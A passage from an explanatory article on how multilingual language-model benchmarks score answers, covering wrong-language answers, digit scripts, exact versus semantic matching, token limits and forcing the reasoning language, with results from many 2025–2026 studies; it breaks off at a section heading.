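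of the plot. KhatianDoc has one task in which the model copies the symbols from an image and another in which it converts them to a decimal. A model that answers 0.2046875 in the copying task has the right value but has not done what the task asks. In the conversion task the value is what counts, and converting the digits before scoring would be reasonable. Separate tasks also make it clear where the models fail. Given the symbols as text and the conversion rule, every model that produced numbers had an average error of 0.40 to 0.42, compared with 0.237 for always guessing the average share.

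In *AraTable* (2025), a test of questions about Arabic tables, human judges accept numbers and yes-or-no answers in any language. They accept the name of a city or university only in Arabic, because a name in another language might mean that the model relied on something other than the table. This seems sensible, though a model could also have read the table correctly and translated the name.

The script of the question can also affect the model's calculation. Reddy and colleagues wrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other digit scripts. All four large models they tested could convert Bengali and Devanagari digits into Western ones without error. But when only the digits in the sums were changed and the rest of the prompt was in English, average accuracy fell by about 66% to 87%. Accuracy improved when the whole prompt was in a language that uses those digits, and most when the prompt also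 included a table matching the two sets of digits.

A second experiment kept Western digits but changed the separators. When answers could be in any format, most of the models did fairly well. When answers had to match the question's format, accuracy fell, most of all for numbers like 922.436,38. Showing the model two worked examples raised accuracy by 20% to 60%, so many of the failures were errors in formatting the answer.

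*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes translations into Indian languages that could use native digits in ordinary sentences but had to keep 0 to 9 in equations, code and web addresses, where a changed digit can break the code or the link. The translation model sometimes changed these digits anyway. When the team removed an instruction that had stressed Hindi digits, detected errors fell from 1,012 to 607, but the average translation quality score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1. The automatic evaluator also made errors, flagging correct equations when its instructions about script were strict and missing real errors when they were looser.

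## Correct answers given in the wrong language

A scorer can convert Bengali digits into Western ones with a table of ten entries, but words need a translation. If a German puzzle has the answer "grün" and a model replies "green", a scorer that compares text marks the reply wrong, although the model solved the puzzle. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with the Qwen3 reasoning models. When the prompt was in a language other than English, Chinese or Russian, the models usually reasoned in English, and sometimes they gave the answer in English too.

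### A puzzle generator in 14 languages

The benchmark is a program that generates puzzles in algebra, arithmetic, logic and other areas. For each task, a generator picks the numbers or words, a template turns them into a question, and a verifier checks the answer. The original program worked only in English. Dobler and colleagues, most of them at Apple, translated the templates, so the same random seed now produces the same puzzle in all 14 languages. They translated 94 of the 104 tasks and left out the rest because they would change in translation. One omitted task was to turn HAND into GLEE by changing one letter at a time. Another asked for the number of days between 05/12/2013 and 06/12/2013, which is 31 in American notation and one in European.

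Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and revised the translations, and two native speakers graded sample puzzles in each of ten languages. Nobody graded samples in Bengali, Telugu or Swahili.

The verifier requires answers in the language of the question, so in Italian it accepts "Vero" but not "True". Many answers, such as 4 for the greatest common divisor of 688 and 716, are the same in every language. Answering in English therefore lowers a model's score only on tasks whose answer is a word.

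The team ran each model eight times on 50 puzzles per task and reported the average accuracy. It also reported language consistency, the share of responses in which both the reasoning and the answer are in the language of the question.

| Model | English: accuracy / consistency | German: accuracy / consistency | Swahili: accuracy / consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 68.1% / 100.0% | 67.3% / 0.0% | 55.4% / 0.0% |
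| Qwen3-8B | 63.1% / 100.0% | 63.9% / 0.3% | 45.8% / 1.1% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 61.2% / 99.6% | 59.6% / 3.3% | 53.4% / 3.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.4% / 98.2% | 26.5% / 93.8% | 20.1% / 76.8% |

A developer choosing a model for German users would make opposite choices depending on which of the two German scores they used. Gemma 3 4B nearly always stays in German but solves only about a quarter of the puzzles.

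The consistency score covers the reasoning trace and the answer together. A response that reasons in English counts as inconsistent whether it ends with "grün" or "green", so Qwen3-8B's 0.3% doesn't show how many of its answers were in English. The team found the "green" replies by reading outputs and reports no count of them. They probably did little to lower Qwen3-8B's score in German, which was slightly higher than its score in English. Its 17-point drop in Swahili must have a different main cause, because its consistency is close to zero in both languages. It may understand Swahili less well, or the unchecked translations may contain errors.

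The consistency score itself can also be wrong. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.0% in English because it kept generating unrelated text after its answers.

### Counting right answers in another language

In *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025) counted correct answers given in the wrong language. They tested systems that search for relevant passages, sometimes in a different language from the question, and add them to the prompt. The four models date from 2024 and have 3 to 9 billion parameters. None is a reasoning model, so they switched languages because of the passages rather than an English thinking trace. The results show how much the scoring can matter, but not how often current reasoning models answer in the wrong language.

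The main test used Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. The team searched Wikipedia in all 42 of its languages and kept the 4,136 questions whose reference answer appeared in at least one passage in any language. Each model answered with no passage, with one passage in the language of the question, and with one in another language. The prompt was written in the language of the question and specified which language to answer in.

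The team posed the same questions in two formats. One question asks which god replaced Enlil as the supreme god of Mesopotamia. In the multiple-choice format, the options are Horus, Inanna, Marduk and Isis, and the correct answer is C. In the open format, the model sees no options and has to write "Marduk".

An open answer counted as correct if the response contained the whole reference answer, character for character, in the language of the question. The team separately counted responses that contained the reference answer in another language. The "any language" column below adds the two counts.

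| Model | Open, passage in question's language | Open, passage in another language | Same, answers in any language | Lettered, passage in question's language | Lettered, passage in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 51.4% | 32.1% | 41.7% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 23.5% | 29.3% | 45.1% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.5% | 37.0% | 42.9% | 65.8% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.6% | 30.3% | 36.4% | 58.3% | 56.9% |

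When models chose from lettered options, the language of the passage changed scores by at most 1.4 points. With open questions, a passage in another language lowered scores by 14.5 to 19.3 points. Correct answers given in the wrong language account for 35% to 50% of that drop. Qi and colleagues conclude that the models understood the passages in any language and mainly had difficulty writing the answer in the right one.

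The matching rule probably explains some of the rest. The team selected passages by searching for the reference answer, so a passage in the question's language contained that answer word for word, and a model could get the mark by copying it. With a passage in another language, the model had to translate, and the rule rejected any translation worded differently from the reference answer. Lettered options remove both problems, so the gap between the formats reflects scoring errors as well as the models' language errors.

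The team found evidence for this on XQuAD, a test with the same 1,190 questions and passages in 12 languages. It read 40 Spanish and Chinese questions where Aya's answer was scored as correct when the passage was in the question's language but incorrect when the passage was in another language. Most of the answers scored as incorrect were good ones in slightly different words.

Rankings on XQuAD can also depend a lot on whether answers in other languages count. When the question was in English and the passage was in another language, the prompt asked for an answer in English.

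| Model, English questions, foreign passages | Right, in English | Right, in the passage's language | Right in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1% | 3.9% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.5% | 5.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.2% | 39.1% | 63.3% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 23.6% | 49.9% | 73.5% |

Aya ranks last if only English answers count, almost 40 points behind Qwen2.5, but first if answers in either language count, so models don't drift only towards English. Averaged over all 12 question languages, Qwen2.5 leads when only answers in the question's language count, but falls behind Gemma and Aya when correct answers in the passage's language also count.

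### What a letter hides

A benchmark with lettered options avoids the language problem because the letter C is the same whether the model was thinking in Hindi or English. But it can't show whether the model could have written the answer in Hindi, or whether it would have thought of Marduk without seeing the name.

Writing an answer and choosing one from a list are different abilities. With passages in the question's language, Aya beat Qwen2.5 by 3.8 points on open questions but trailed it by 3.5 on multiple-choice questions. Both rankings are correct, but only the one from open questions measures how well models write answers in the user's own language.

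*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in a competition on everyday cultural knowledge, with questions about things like food, school and holidays in particular places. On Ireland, GPT-4.1 scored 91.1% with lettered options, 60.0% when it wrote the answers in English and 41.0% when it wrote them in Irish. Much of the drop from 91.1% to 60.0% comes from removing the options. The wrong options reflect customs in other countries, and a model can rule them out more easily than it can avoid inventing similar answers itself. On France, though, GPT-4.1 scored higher when it wrote in French (78.6%) than in English (67.4%).

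Extracting answers can be a problem even on multiple-choice tests. Without a passage, Aya scored only 3.2% on the multiple-choice Amharic questions, far below chance, and 8.0% on the open-ended ones. It probably often failed to return a readable letter.

### Is it an error?

A correct answer in the wrong language is a failure for someone who needs it in a particular language. Qi and colleagues say that most users would find such answers useless. In medicine the harm could be greater. *CURE-Med* (2026), a study of medical reasoning in many languages, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the right language only 1.90% of the time for Amharic and 2.15% for Yoruba. A patient who reads no English cannot use a correct diagnosis written in English. If the prompt named the language, the model has also failed to follow an instruction.

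The argument for accepting these answers is that a model that replies "green" has understood a German question and solved the puzzle. If the score is supposed to measure reasoning, marking the answer wrong makes the model look worse at reasoning in German, when it only failed to translate its last word. *CURE-Med* reports 36.62% accuracy and 1.47% language consistency for a medical model, OpenBioLLM-Llama3-8B. A scorer that required both a correct answer and the right language could give it at most 1.47%, the same as a model that knew almost no medicine.

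Some studies, such as *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), accept a response only if it is correct and in the requested language. That paper acknowledges that this rule can confuse reasoning ability with following instructions.

The Reasoning Gym also provides rewards for reinforcement learning. A reward that rejects "green" teaches the model to write "grün", which is what German users want. The same strictness is a problem only when the result is reported as a measure of reasoning, much as the Open LLM Leaderboard's closing sentence affected its maths scores.

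### The case for exact matching

To reduce the many false negatives caused by wording, a scorer could compare meanings instead. One common method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and accepts the answer if its list is close enough to the reference's. The SemEval organisers deliberately rejected such methods because a wrong answer can be close in meaning to the right one, which is the strongest argument for string matching. For example, "croissant" is close in meaning to "bread", but if people in a region eat croissants for breakfast, "bread" is the wrong answer.

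The reference answers in this test come from local people. For each newly added region, at least five native speakers answered the questions independently, without language models or search engines. Each could give several answers, and the team merged "apple" with "apples" but kept "fruit" separate from "mango". A scorer that accepted anything close in meaning would remove the distinctions the speakers were recruited to supply. It would also favour models that give vague answers, since "bread" is close in meaning to many breakfast foods.

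The organisers loosened exact matching in two ways. Native speakers listed other forms of each answer, such as "duren" and "buah duren" (durian fruit) beside "durén". The scorer then normalised the text according to the language. It reduced words to their dictionary form (lemmatisation) or cut off their endings (stemming) in languages whose words take many endings, such as Arabic. It removed accents in Spanish, French and Greek.

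This has its own risks, because the French "pâte" (dough) and "pâté" become the same word without accents. It can also leave many correct answers unmatched. GUIR, one of the competing teams, had people mark its Persian answers, and they scored the system 18 points higher than the organisers' scorer had. GUIR was checking its own system in one language, so the gap may be smaller for other systems. The organisers call marking short answers an open problem.

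Their argument also applies more to similarity scores than to other methods that judge meaning. A person who knows the region can accept a synonym and still reject "bread". *TARAZ* (2026), a benchmark of Persian cultural questions, scores answers with exact matching, word overlap, similarity of meaning and GPT-5 as a judge. Using several methods shows where they disagree, and a Persian speaker's time would be best spent checking those answers.

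### Word endings and foreign names

Normalisation would only partly match one of Aya's Spanish answers to its reference. The reference was "evolución de la lengua y la literatura alemanas" (evolution of the German language and literature), and Aya wrote "evolución del idioma y la literatura alemana". Lemmatisation would match "alemana" with "alemanas", but not "idioma" with "lengua", two different words for "language".

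Qi and colleagues searched for the reference inside the response, which avoids some problems with word endings. A reference of "grün" (green) would match "grünes", the form German uses before some nouns. But it would also match "hellgrün" (light green) and "nicht grün" (not green), and a reference of "grünes" would not match "grün".

Names are harder because writers using another script have to spell them by sound, often in more than one way. For a Chinese question whose answer was "Aristotelian cosmology", Aya gave three different answers, one each for passages in English, Arabic and Greek. Two spelled Aristotle's name differently from the reference, and the third matched the spelling but used another word for cosmology. The team considered all three correct, but the scorer rejected them.

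*XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) tests this more broadly. Each question requires facts from two passages, and the languages of the question and passages are drawn at random from a set of 24. In one example, the question is in Portuguese and the passages are in Swedish and Dutch. The answer must be in the language of the question, and the benchmark accepts only one form of it.

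Their main score, F1, gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. The original code split text into words at spaces, but Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words. An answer that matched most of the reference could therefore get no credit. Barati and colleagues rescored three models' answers by comparing single characters in these languages and making some smaller changes.

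| Scores affected | Gain in F1 from the new scoring, across the three models |
|---|---|
| All 24 languages together | 2.8 to 3.2 points |
| Chinese | 22.3 to 26.1 points |
| Japanese | 24.1 to 28.7 points |
| Thai | 13.7 to 17.2 points |

GPT-4o mini ranked first overall, Llama 3.1 70B second and Qwen2 72B third under both scoring rules. But the old scoring would have made comparisons between languages badly wrong. Llama scores 46.5 in Chinese with the new scoring and would have scored between 20 and 24 with the old.

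A scorer can't tell an answer's language from its script, either. People who write in Thai or Greek may keep FIFA, a chemical formula or a person's name in Latin letters. The answer to the Portuguese question is *Animorphs*, a book series with the same title in Portuguese and English. In a sample of 460 translated reference answers from the version used for the model scores, 116 were exact copies of the English. Some were correctly left in English, and others may have been translation failures. If the reference keeps a name in Latin letters, a model that correctly spells it in Thai script gets no credit. Barati and colleagues don't use F1 to judge whether an answer is in the right language, and say that this needs a separate check by a language detector or by people.

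### Reporting content and language separately

A benchmark can report language compliance alongside content accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct regardless of language. Four possible replies to the German puzzle show what information is missing when a benchmark reports only a single strict score.

| Reply | Right in any language | In German | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
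| grün | yes | yes | correct |
| green | yes | no | wrong |
| rot (red) | no | yes | wrong |
| red | no | no | wrong |

*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracy and language compliance for Qwen3-32B. On MMLU questions in six languages, translating the instructions into the language of the question gave 51.8% accuracy and 45.2% compliance. Leaving the instructions in English raised accuracy to 60.5% but cut compliance to 8.4%. English instructions look better on accuracy alone, but almost all the answers would be in the wrong language for the user. Someone who writes instructions in English might be happy with an English answer, though, so low compliance isn't always a fault. On MGSM, English instructions lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 57.0% and compliance from 65.6% to 6.8%.

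Measuring content accuracy requires reference answers in every language the model might use, or a judge that can read them all. Adding references also creates accidental matches. For example, "Gift" is German for "poison", so a scorer that ignores capitals and accepts English answers would mark it correct when the expected answer is "gift".

Compliance with the requested language also needs careful scoring. Reviewers checked the language of 972 responses for *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a study of how models judge their own answers. They found 61.4% in the requested language, 15.4% in another and 9.5% in a mixture. A further 12.7% had no identifiable language, often because the response was just an option letter, and the rest were empty or refusals. Leaving out the responses with no identifiable language raises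 compliance from 61.4% to 70.3%, and counting them as compliant raises it to 74.1%. An automatic detector agreed with the reviewers on 85.6% of the responses, so small differences in compliance between models may come from the detector.

Language checks for reasoning models should score the final answer separately from the reasoning trace. Otherwise, a model that reasons in English and answers in German gets the same 0% as one that never uses German.

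Content accuracy and compliance don't show how often a reply was correct in both content and language. Suppose one model gives each of the four replies in the table once, while another replies "grün" twice and "red" twice. Both have 50% content accuracy and 50% compliance, but the first gives a German user a correct German answer a quarter of the time and the second does so half the time. The scorer has already marked each reply for content and language, so reporting the share that got both right requires no extra marking.

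## Making a model reason in the user's language

Benchmarks usually label a score by the language of the questions. A "French" maths score is the share of maths questions in French that a model got right, whichever language it reasoned in. If it reasoned in English, the score measures how well it reads French and then does maths in English. To measure how well it reasons in French, evaluators have to make it do so, and the methods for this can themselves lower the score.

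In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the question language and the reasoning language separately. Their benchmark, XReasoning, has 370 questions in 11 languages. It combines MGSM with harder questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and from GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. They translated the harder questions with GPT-4o mini.

The team tested six open models: four Distilled-R1 models from DeepSeek and two Skywork-OR1 models. Each prompt told the model which language to think in. The 11 question languages and 11 reasoning languages made 121 combinations, including some that few users would want, such as a Swahili question with a Japanese trace.

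### Which language the model really used

To check whether the model had reasoned in the requested language, the team ran langdetect on the text between the thinking trace's opening and closing markers. This program compares a text with language profiles built from Wikipedia and returns the most likely language. It can mislabel traces that mix languages or consist mostly of formulas. It labelled many of the traces requested in Japanese as Chinese, so native speakers checked them at the team's request and confirmed that the model had been thinking in Chinese.

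These are the results for Distilled-R1-32B on the 60 AIME problems, when the question and the requested reasoning were in the same language.

| Question and requested reasoning | Language of the traces |
|---|---|
| English | 100% English |
| Russian | 99.8% Russian |
| Telugu | 96.7% Telugu |
| German | 96.4% German |
| Thai | 41.7% Thai, 35.7% Chinese, 16.0% English |
| Swahili | 25.0% Swahili, 75.0% English |
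| Japanese | 8.8% Japanese, 80.2% Chinese |
| French | 3.3% French, 96.7% English |

On the French questions, the model reasoned in English 58 times out of 60, although the prompt asked for French. Ranking languages by this model's AIME scores would therefore compare English reasoning about French questions with Telugu reasoning about Telugu questions. The full-sized R1 also reverted to English when the team asked for French.

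### Starting the trace for the model

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. To steer the reasoning language, the team inserted the French for "By request, I will start thinking in French" right after the marker that opens the reasoning trace. The model continued as if it had written that sentence itself, and having French text in the trace made it more likely to continue in French.

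The table gives average results on AIME over all the combinations of languages.

| Model | Compliance, instruction only | Compliance, with opening sentence | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, with opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled-R1-1.5B | 49.0% | 86.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Distilled-R1-7B | 48.5% | 90.7% | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| Distilled-R1-14B | 40.9% | 95.9% | 27.2% | 14.4% |
| Distilled-R1-32B | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
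| Skywork-OR1-7B | 27.6% | 84.1% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |

Every model lost at least a third of its accuracy, and the ranking changed. Distilled-R1-14B led Distilled-R1-32B by 1.7 points with the instruction alone and trailed it by 2.6 with the opening sentence, while Skywork-OR1-7B's lead over the 32B model shrank from 5.7 points to almost nothing. With only 60 different problems, a two-point lead doesn't show which model is better, but switching language clearly reduced some models' accuracy more than others'.

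The loss in accuracy was smaller on GPQA, where Distilled-R1-32B fell from 40.3% to 33.4%. On MGSM its accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%. The model had already used the requested language in 94% of its MGSM traces, so the opening sentence could change the language of only a few.

Answer matching is unlikely to have caused the drop. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and GPQA answers are letters, so words in the wrong language and thousands separators can't cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. The scorer compared exact text, so it would reject a number in Bengali digits, but that could affect only a few of the 11 languages.

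### What else could have lowered the scores

The opening sentence may disrupt a model's reasoning, because it interrupts the way the model learnt to start. This is probably not the main cause, since the team used the same kind of sentence to ask for English, and English reasoning still beat reasoning in the other languages. But an opening in Swahili may disrupt a model more than one in English, because the model saw so little Swahili reasoning in training.

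Translation errors can't easily explain why one model scored lower with the opening sentence than without it, because the models saw the same questions in both cases. The errors could still distort a comparison between Thai and German, since GPT-4o mini may have garbled some questions and the team only spot-checked its translations.

Missing answers are a bigger worry. The scorer looked for a boxed answer, and the team capped outputs at 16,392 tokens, so unfinished traces and unboxed answers counted as wrong. A second experiment suggests this happened often, at least in the smaller models. The team trained Distilled-R1-7B on 100 solved maths problems translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu, then asked it to reason in that language about questions in all 11 languages.

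| Training language | Compliance on AIME | Accuracy on AIME | Accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 41.5% → 76.4% | 14.6% → 4.9% | 27.4% → 12.1% |
| Thai | 29.1% → 99.6% | 18.6% → 4.6% | 27.5% → 9.1% |
| Telugu | 15.8% → 99.6% | 24.3% → 0.2% | 33.5% → 3.0% |

GPQA questions have four options, so a model that boxed a random letter every time would score about 25%. The Telugu-trained model scored 3.0%, which is too low for bad reasoning alone to explain. Most of its outputs must have contained no answer the scorer could use. Training on 250 problems instead of 100 didn't reliably help.

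This calculation doesn't work for the 32B model, which scored above chance on GPQA even with the opening sentence. Its 8.5-point drop on AIME may come mostly from worse reasoning, or partly from unfinished reasoning.

### Token limits and long scripts

A limit on output length can by itself create a gap between languages. A tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, works best on the languages most common in its training data and cuts other scripts into more pieces. In *PLURAMATH*, Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the same maths problems with one Qwen model's tokeniser and found the Hindi, Odia and Amharic versions notably longer than those in Latin or Cyrillic script. If a solution took 1,200 tokens in English and 3,000 in Amharic, a 2,000-token limit would leave room for the English solution but cut off the Amharic one two-thirds of the way through,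 even if the model reasoned equally well in both.

PluraMath has 500 problems, from school maths to olympiad level, in 18 underrepresented languages ranging from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 native speakers. Native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science checked the machine translations. The team tested 27 models with a limit of 2,000 completion tokens, chosen after trials with three models on widely used languages. People who read a sample of the outputs found that the limit frequently cut models off before they finished reasoning, including in the widely used languages.

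The way PluraMath averages its scores makes this worse. If $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the accuracies on the four difficulty levels, from easiest to hardest, the overall score is

$$\frac{a_1 + 2a_2 + 4a_3 + 8a_4}{15}.$$

The hardest level counts for more than half of the total, and those are the problems that need the longest reasoning.

A tight limit can also hide a gap between languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash put its answer in the required box in only about a quarter of its responses, and scored 6.3 on the four widely used languages and 6.1 on the new ones. Both scores are so low that there was little room for a gap, which makes the comparison close to meaningless. GPT-5.4 boxed its answer nearly every time and scored 16.2 and 15.7, which is better evidence of a small gap.

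Hämmerl and colleagues conclude that strong results correlate mainly with a general ability to follow instructions. Part of that link may come from the token limit, because a response cut off before its boxed answer counts both as wrong and as a failure to follow the format. Some scores also fell below those published for the original benchmark, which the team suggests is because it ran each question only once. But a single run makes a score noisier without lowering it on average, so the token limit is a likelier reason. It is unclear how strictly the limit applied, since the paper reports average outputs of over 3,000 tokens for some models.

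Token limits only partly explain why models do worse when they reason in the user's language. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens on GPQA and still found that models did much better reasoning in English than in the question's language. The gap was larger on GPQA than on MGSM, which matches the XReasoning results.

### Comparing the same questions in pairs

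*MGSM-Pro*, the maths test with changed numbers, asked DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain their working either in English or in the language of the question, without forcing an opening sentence. Thinking mode was off, so the language being varied was that of the visible working. Each language had 1,240 questions, made up of five versions of each of 248 problems.

| Question language | DeepSeek V3, English working | DeepSeek V3, native working | Gemini 2.5 Flash, English working | Gemini 2.5 Flash, native working |
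|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.3% | 78.4% |
| Amharic | 71.9% | 69.9% | 71.0% | 68.1% |
| Igbo | 64.6% | 61.3% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| Yoruba | 57.1% | 53.7% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| Twi | 38.0% | 37.7% | 51.5% | 51.0% |
| French | 87.8% | 86.0% | 77.5% | 79.0% |
| Chinese | 89.9% | 90.3% | 78.0% | 79.3% |

To test whether such gaps are larger than chance would produce, the team used McNemar's test, which looks only at questions where the two runs disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the English run got right and $c$ the number that only the native run got right. If the language made no difference, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and

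$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

would rarely exceed 1.64. Gemini's gap in Yoruba is about 47 questions. If the runs disagreed on 301 questions, 174 one way and 127 the other, $z$ would be 47 / √301, or about 2.7, and the gap would count as significant.

Models scored significantly higher when reasoning in English on problems in Swahili, Amharic, Igbo and Yoruba. The difference was not significant for Chinese, and the models did badly in Twi either way. The results for the first four languages look solid because they hold for both models, but the test slightly overstates their strength. It treats the five versions of each problem as independent, although a model that misunderstands one version will often misunderstand the others. The test was also one-sided, so it could not show that reasoning in the problem's language was better, as it may have been for DeepSeek V3 in Japanese (82.8%,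 against 79.8% when reasoning in English).

The English questions give a rough measure of noise. Both prompts ask the model to reason in English on these questions, yet the scores still differed by 0.9 points for DeepSeek and 0.7 for Gemini. Gaps of two to four points are therefore real but small compared with the 8.5 points that Distilled-R1-32B lost on AIME.

Making a model reason in the user's language sometimes doesn't lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues used a similar opening sentence on a multilingual version of MMLU. For the largest model they tested, Distilled-R1-Llama-70B, average accuracy over 15 languages rose from 68.6% to 71.3%. In Hindi, the share of the trace written in Hindi rose from 4% to 73%, and accuracy rose from 65% to 75%. Zhao and colleagues measured compliance sentence by sentence, whereas Qi and colleagues gave each whole trace one label, so their compliance percentages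 aren't directly comparable. The same method lowered accuracy for Yoruba and for the smallest model. Because the effect on accuracy depends on the model, the language and the task, a benchmark can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points.

### Swapping traces between languages

Zhao and colleagues swapped reasoning traces between languages to find out whether a model loses marks in Telugu when reading the question, reasoning or giving the final answer. They had Distilled-R1-14B reason about MGSM questions in each language, then gave it a question in one language with the trace from another and asked for the final answer immediately.

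The model's accuracy on Chinese questions fell to 40% with Telugu traces, and its accuracy on Telugu questions rose to 87% with Chinese traces. Most of the accuracy loss therefore occurs while the model is writing the trace. The 87% is weak evidence of how well the model reads Telugu, though, because a finished Chinese trace usually contains the answer.

The language of the question and the language of the trace each had a smaller effect. Swahili traces led to 26% accuracy with Swahili questions and 33% with English ones. Translating the Swahili and Telugu traces into English before passing them on usually raised accuracy, although the reasoning was the same.

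### Harder problems change the language

A single compliance figure for a whole benchmark can hide a switch of language partway through. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (Shafique and Marchisio, 2026) reports the share of traces in the requested language (thinking-language consistency) and the same share for final answers (answer-language consistency) at each of four difficulty levels. The tests used PolyMath, the benchmark that PluraMath extends, in eight languages, with a limit of 65,536 tokens.

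Distilled-R1-7B gave the oddest results. Its accuracy rose when the problems became harder.

| Question language | Accuracy, easiest level | Accuracy, next level | Traces in that language, easiest level | Traces in that language, next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 47.5% | 50.9% | 97.9% | 1.6% |
| Swahili | 4.5% | 35.7% | 89.9% | 1.9% |
| Telugu | 22.9% | 41.9% | 99.2% | 11.7% |

The model reasoned in the user's language on the easiest problems but almost never on the harder ones. Shafique and Marchisio conclude that it became more accurate by switching to a language it reasons in better. That is plausible, but the problems also changed. Easy school problems are often word problems, while harder ones rely more on formulas, which a model can follow without understanding much Swahili. The same model also scored between 3% and 6% on Swahili MGSM when Qi and colleagues asked it to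 reason in Japanese, Thai or Telugu, so it may have trouble with Swahili word problems whatever language it reasons in. Forcing the model to reason in Swahili on the harder problems would test whether switching languages made it more accurate.

Measuring the language of the trace and the answer separately also changes the assessment of some models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic when asked to, at any difficulty level, but its final answers were in the requested language at least 90% of the time in all eight languages, even on the hardest problems. It would suit an Arabic speaker who only wants an answer, but not one who wants to check the working. In the Chinese tests, the share of OLMo-3-7B-Think's answers written in Chinese dropped from 77.6% on the easiest level to 13.9% on the next.

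### Is it wrong to reason in English?

Reasoning in English is a legitimate way to solve a problem if only the answer matters. A Yoruba speaker who asks how much paint to buy gains nothing from Yoruba reasoning that leads to the wrong amount. MGSM-Pro takes this approach in its main results, asking every model to reason in English because earlier studies had found that this works better. The paper states this openly, so readers can tell that its Yoruba score measures English reasoning on Yoruba questions. Reporting the same kind of score as "reasoning in Yoruba" would be misleading.

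But a model that reasons in English must still understand the question in the user's language, and it can lose part of the meaning. In the MGSM-Pro tests, DeepSeek V3 scored 98.4% on the original questions in English and 48.0% in Twi, reasoning in English both times. A model judge found signs that it had misunderstood the language in 62.0% of its Twi responses and 1.2% of its English ones. Arithmetic errors stayed at about 2% to 6% in every language.

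Saji and colleagues use "lost in translation" to describe errors in which a model reasoning in English mistranslates or drops part of the question. They had GPT-4o mini check for these errors in the English reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. On MGSM, it attributed 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages to them, compared with 30% in high-resource languages.

These are shares of the wrong answers only. If a model that reasons in English gets 90% of the questions right, translation errors at the 77% rate lower its score by 7.7 points. The judge was also fairly rough, agreeing with human annotators on 77% of 150 cases, and it didn't check whether the model would have answered correctly by reasoning in the original language.

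One of the team's examples shows how hard it is to tell whether the model or the question caused an error. In a Hindi question, Mike is meant to write two five-page letters a week to each of three people, at six minutes a page, which takes three hours. The model answered correctly when it reasoned in Hindi, but in English it assumed two letters in total and answered two hours. Saji and colleagues count this as a mistranslation by the model. But the Hindi sentence reads most naturally as "they send 2 letters each week", without saying that each person gets two. That detail was probably lost when the question was translated from English, much as in some of the faulty MGSM questions.

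The case against reasoning in English is stronger when users must read the trace. A teacher checking a pupil's method or an auditor looking for unsafe reasoning can't use a trace in a language they don't know. Qi and colleagues assume that a trace in the user's language would increase trust, but they didn't test this with users.

A readable trace is useful only if its reasoning supports the model's answer. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from each trace, translated the rest into English and asked a model judge which option the reasoning supported. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, the judge's choice differed from the model's answer in 0.91% of English cases and 8.5% of Korean ones. Accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 81.1%, so accuracy alone would understate the difference between the two languages. Some of the Korean mismatches may come from the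 translation or the judge, which matched the agreed human choice on only 62.5% of 24 test traces.

Zhao and colleagues tested the link between trace and answer by changing a number in the last sentence of the trace. Distilled-R1-32B repeated the false number in 12% of English cases, 46% of French ones and 61% of Thai ones. The answer seems to depend more on the trace in French and Thai, which helps readers see where it came from but also makes an error at the end of the trace more likely to reach the answer. The English rate could instead be low because the model had memorised some of the English answers.

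Users who ask in different languages can also get the same correct answer with different explanations. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared the written steps of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, in seven languages. They kept only cases where both answers were correct and scored how closely the content matched, from 0 for unrelated sentences to 1 for a translation. Opus 4.6 scored between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three benchmarks. English explanations of a question and a reworded version of it matched more closely than explanations of the same question in English and another language, so language accounts for part of the difference. The team does not treat a low score as a failure, because two correct solutions can have few steps in common.

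## A strict checker and a model judge mark the same answers

Some of the evidence about reasoning in other languages came from model judges, which sometimes disagreed with human annotators. Rule-based scorers also make mistakes, as the Open LLM Leaderboard showed. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly by having a strict checker and a model judge mark the same 400 maths responses. The judge accepted every answer that the checker accepted, plus 59 that the checker rejected.

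### The audit of 400 responses

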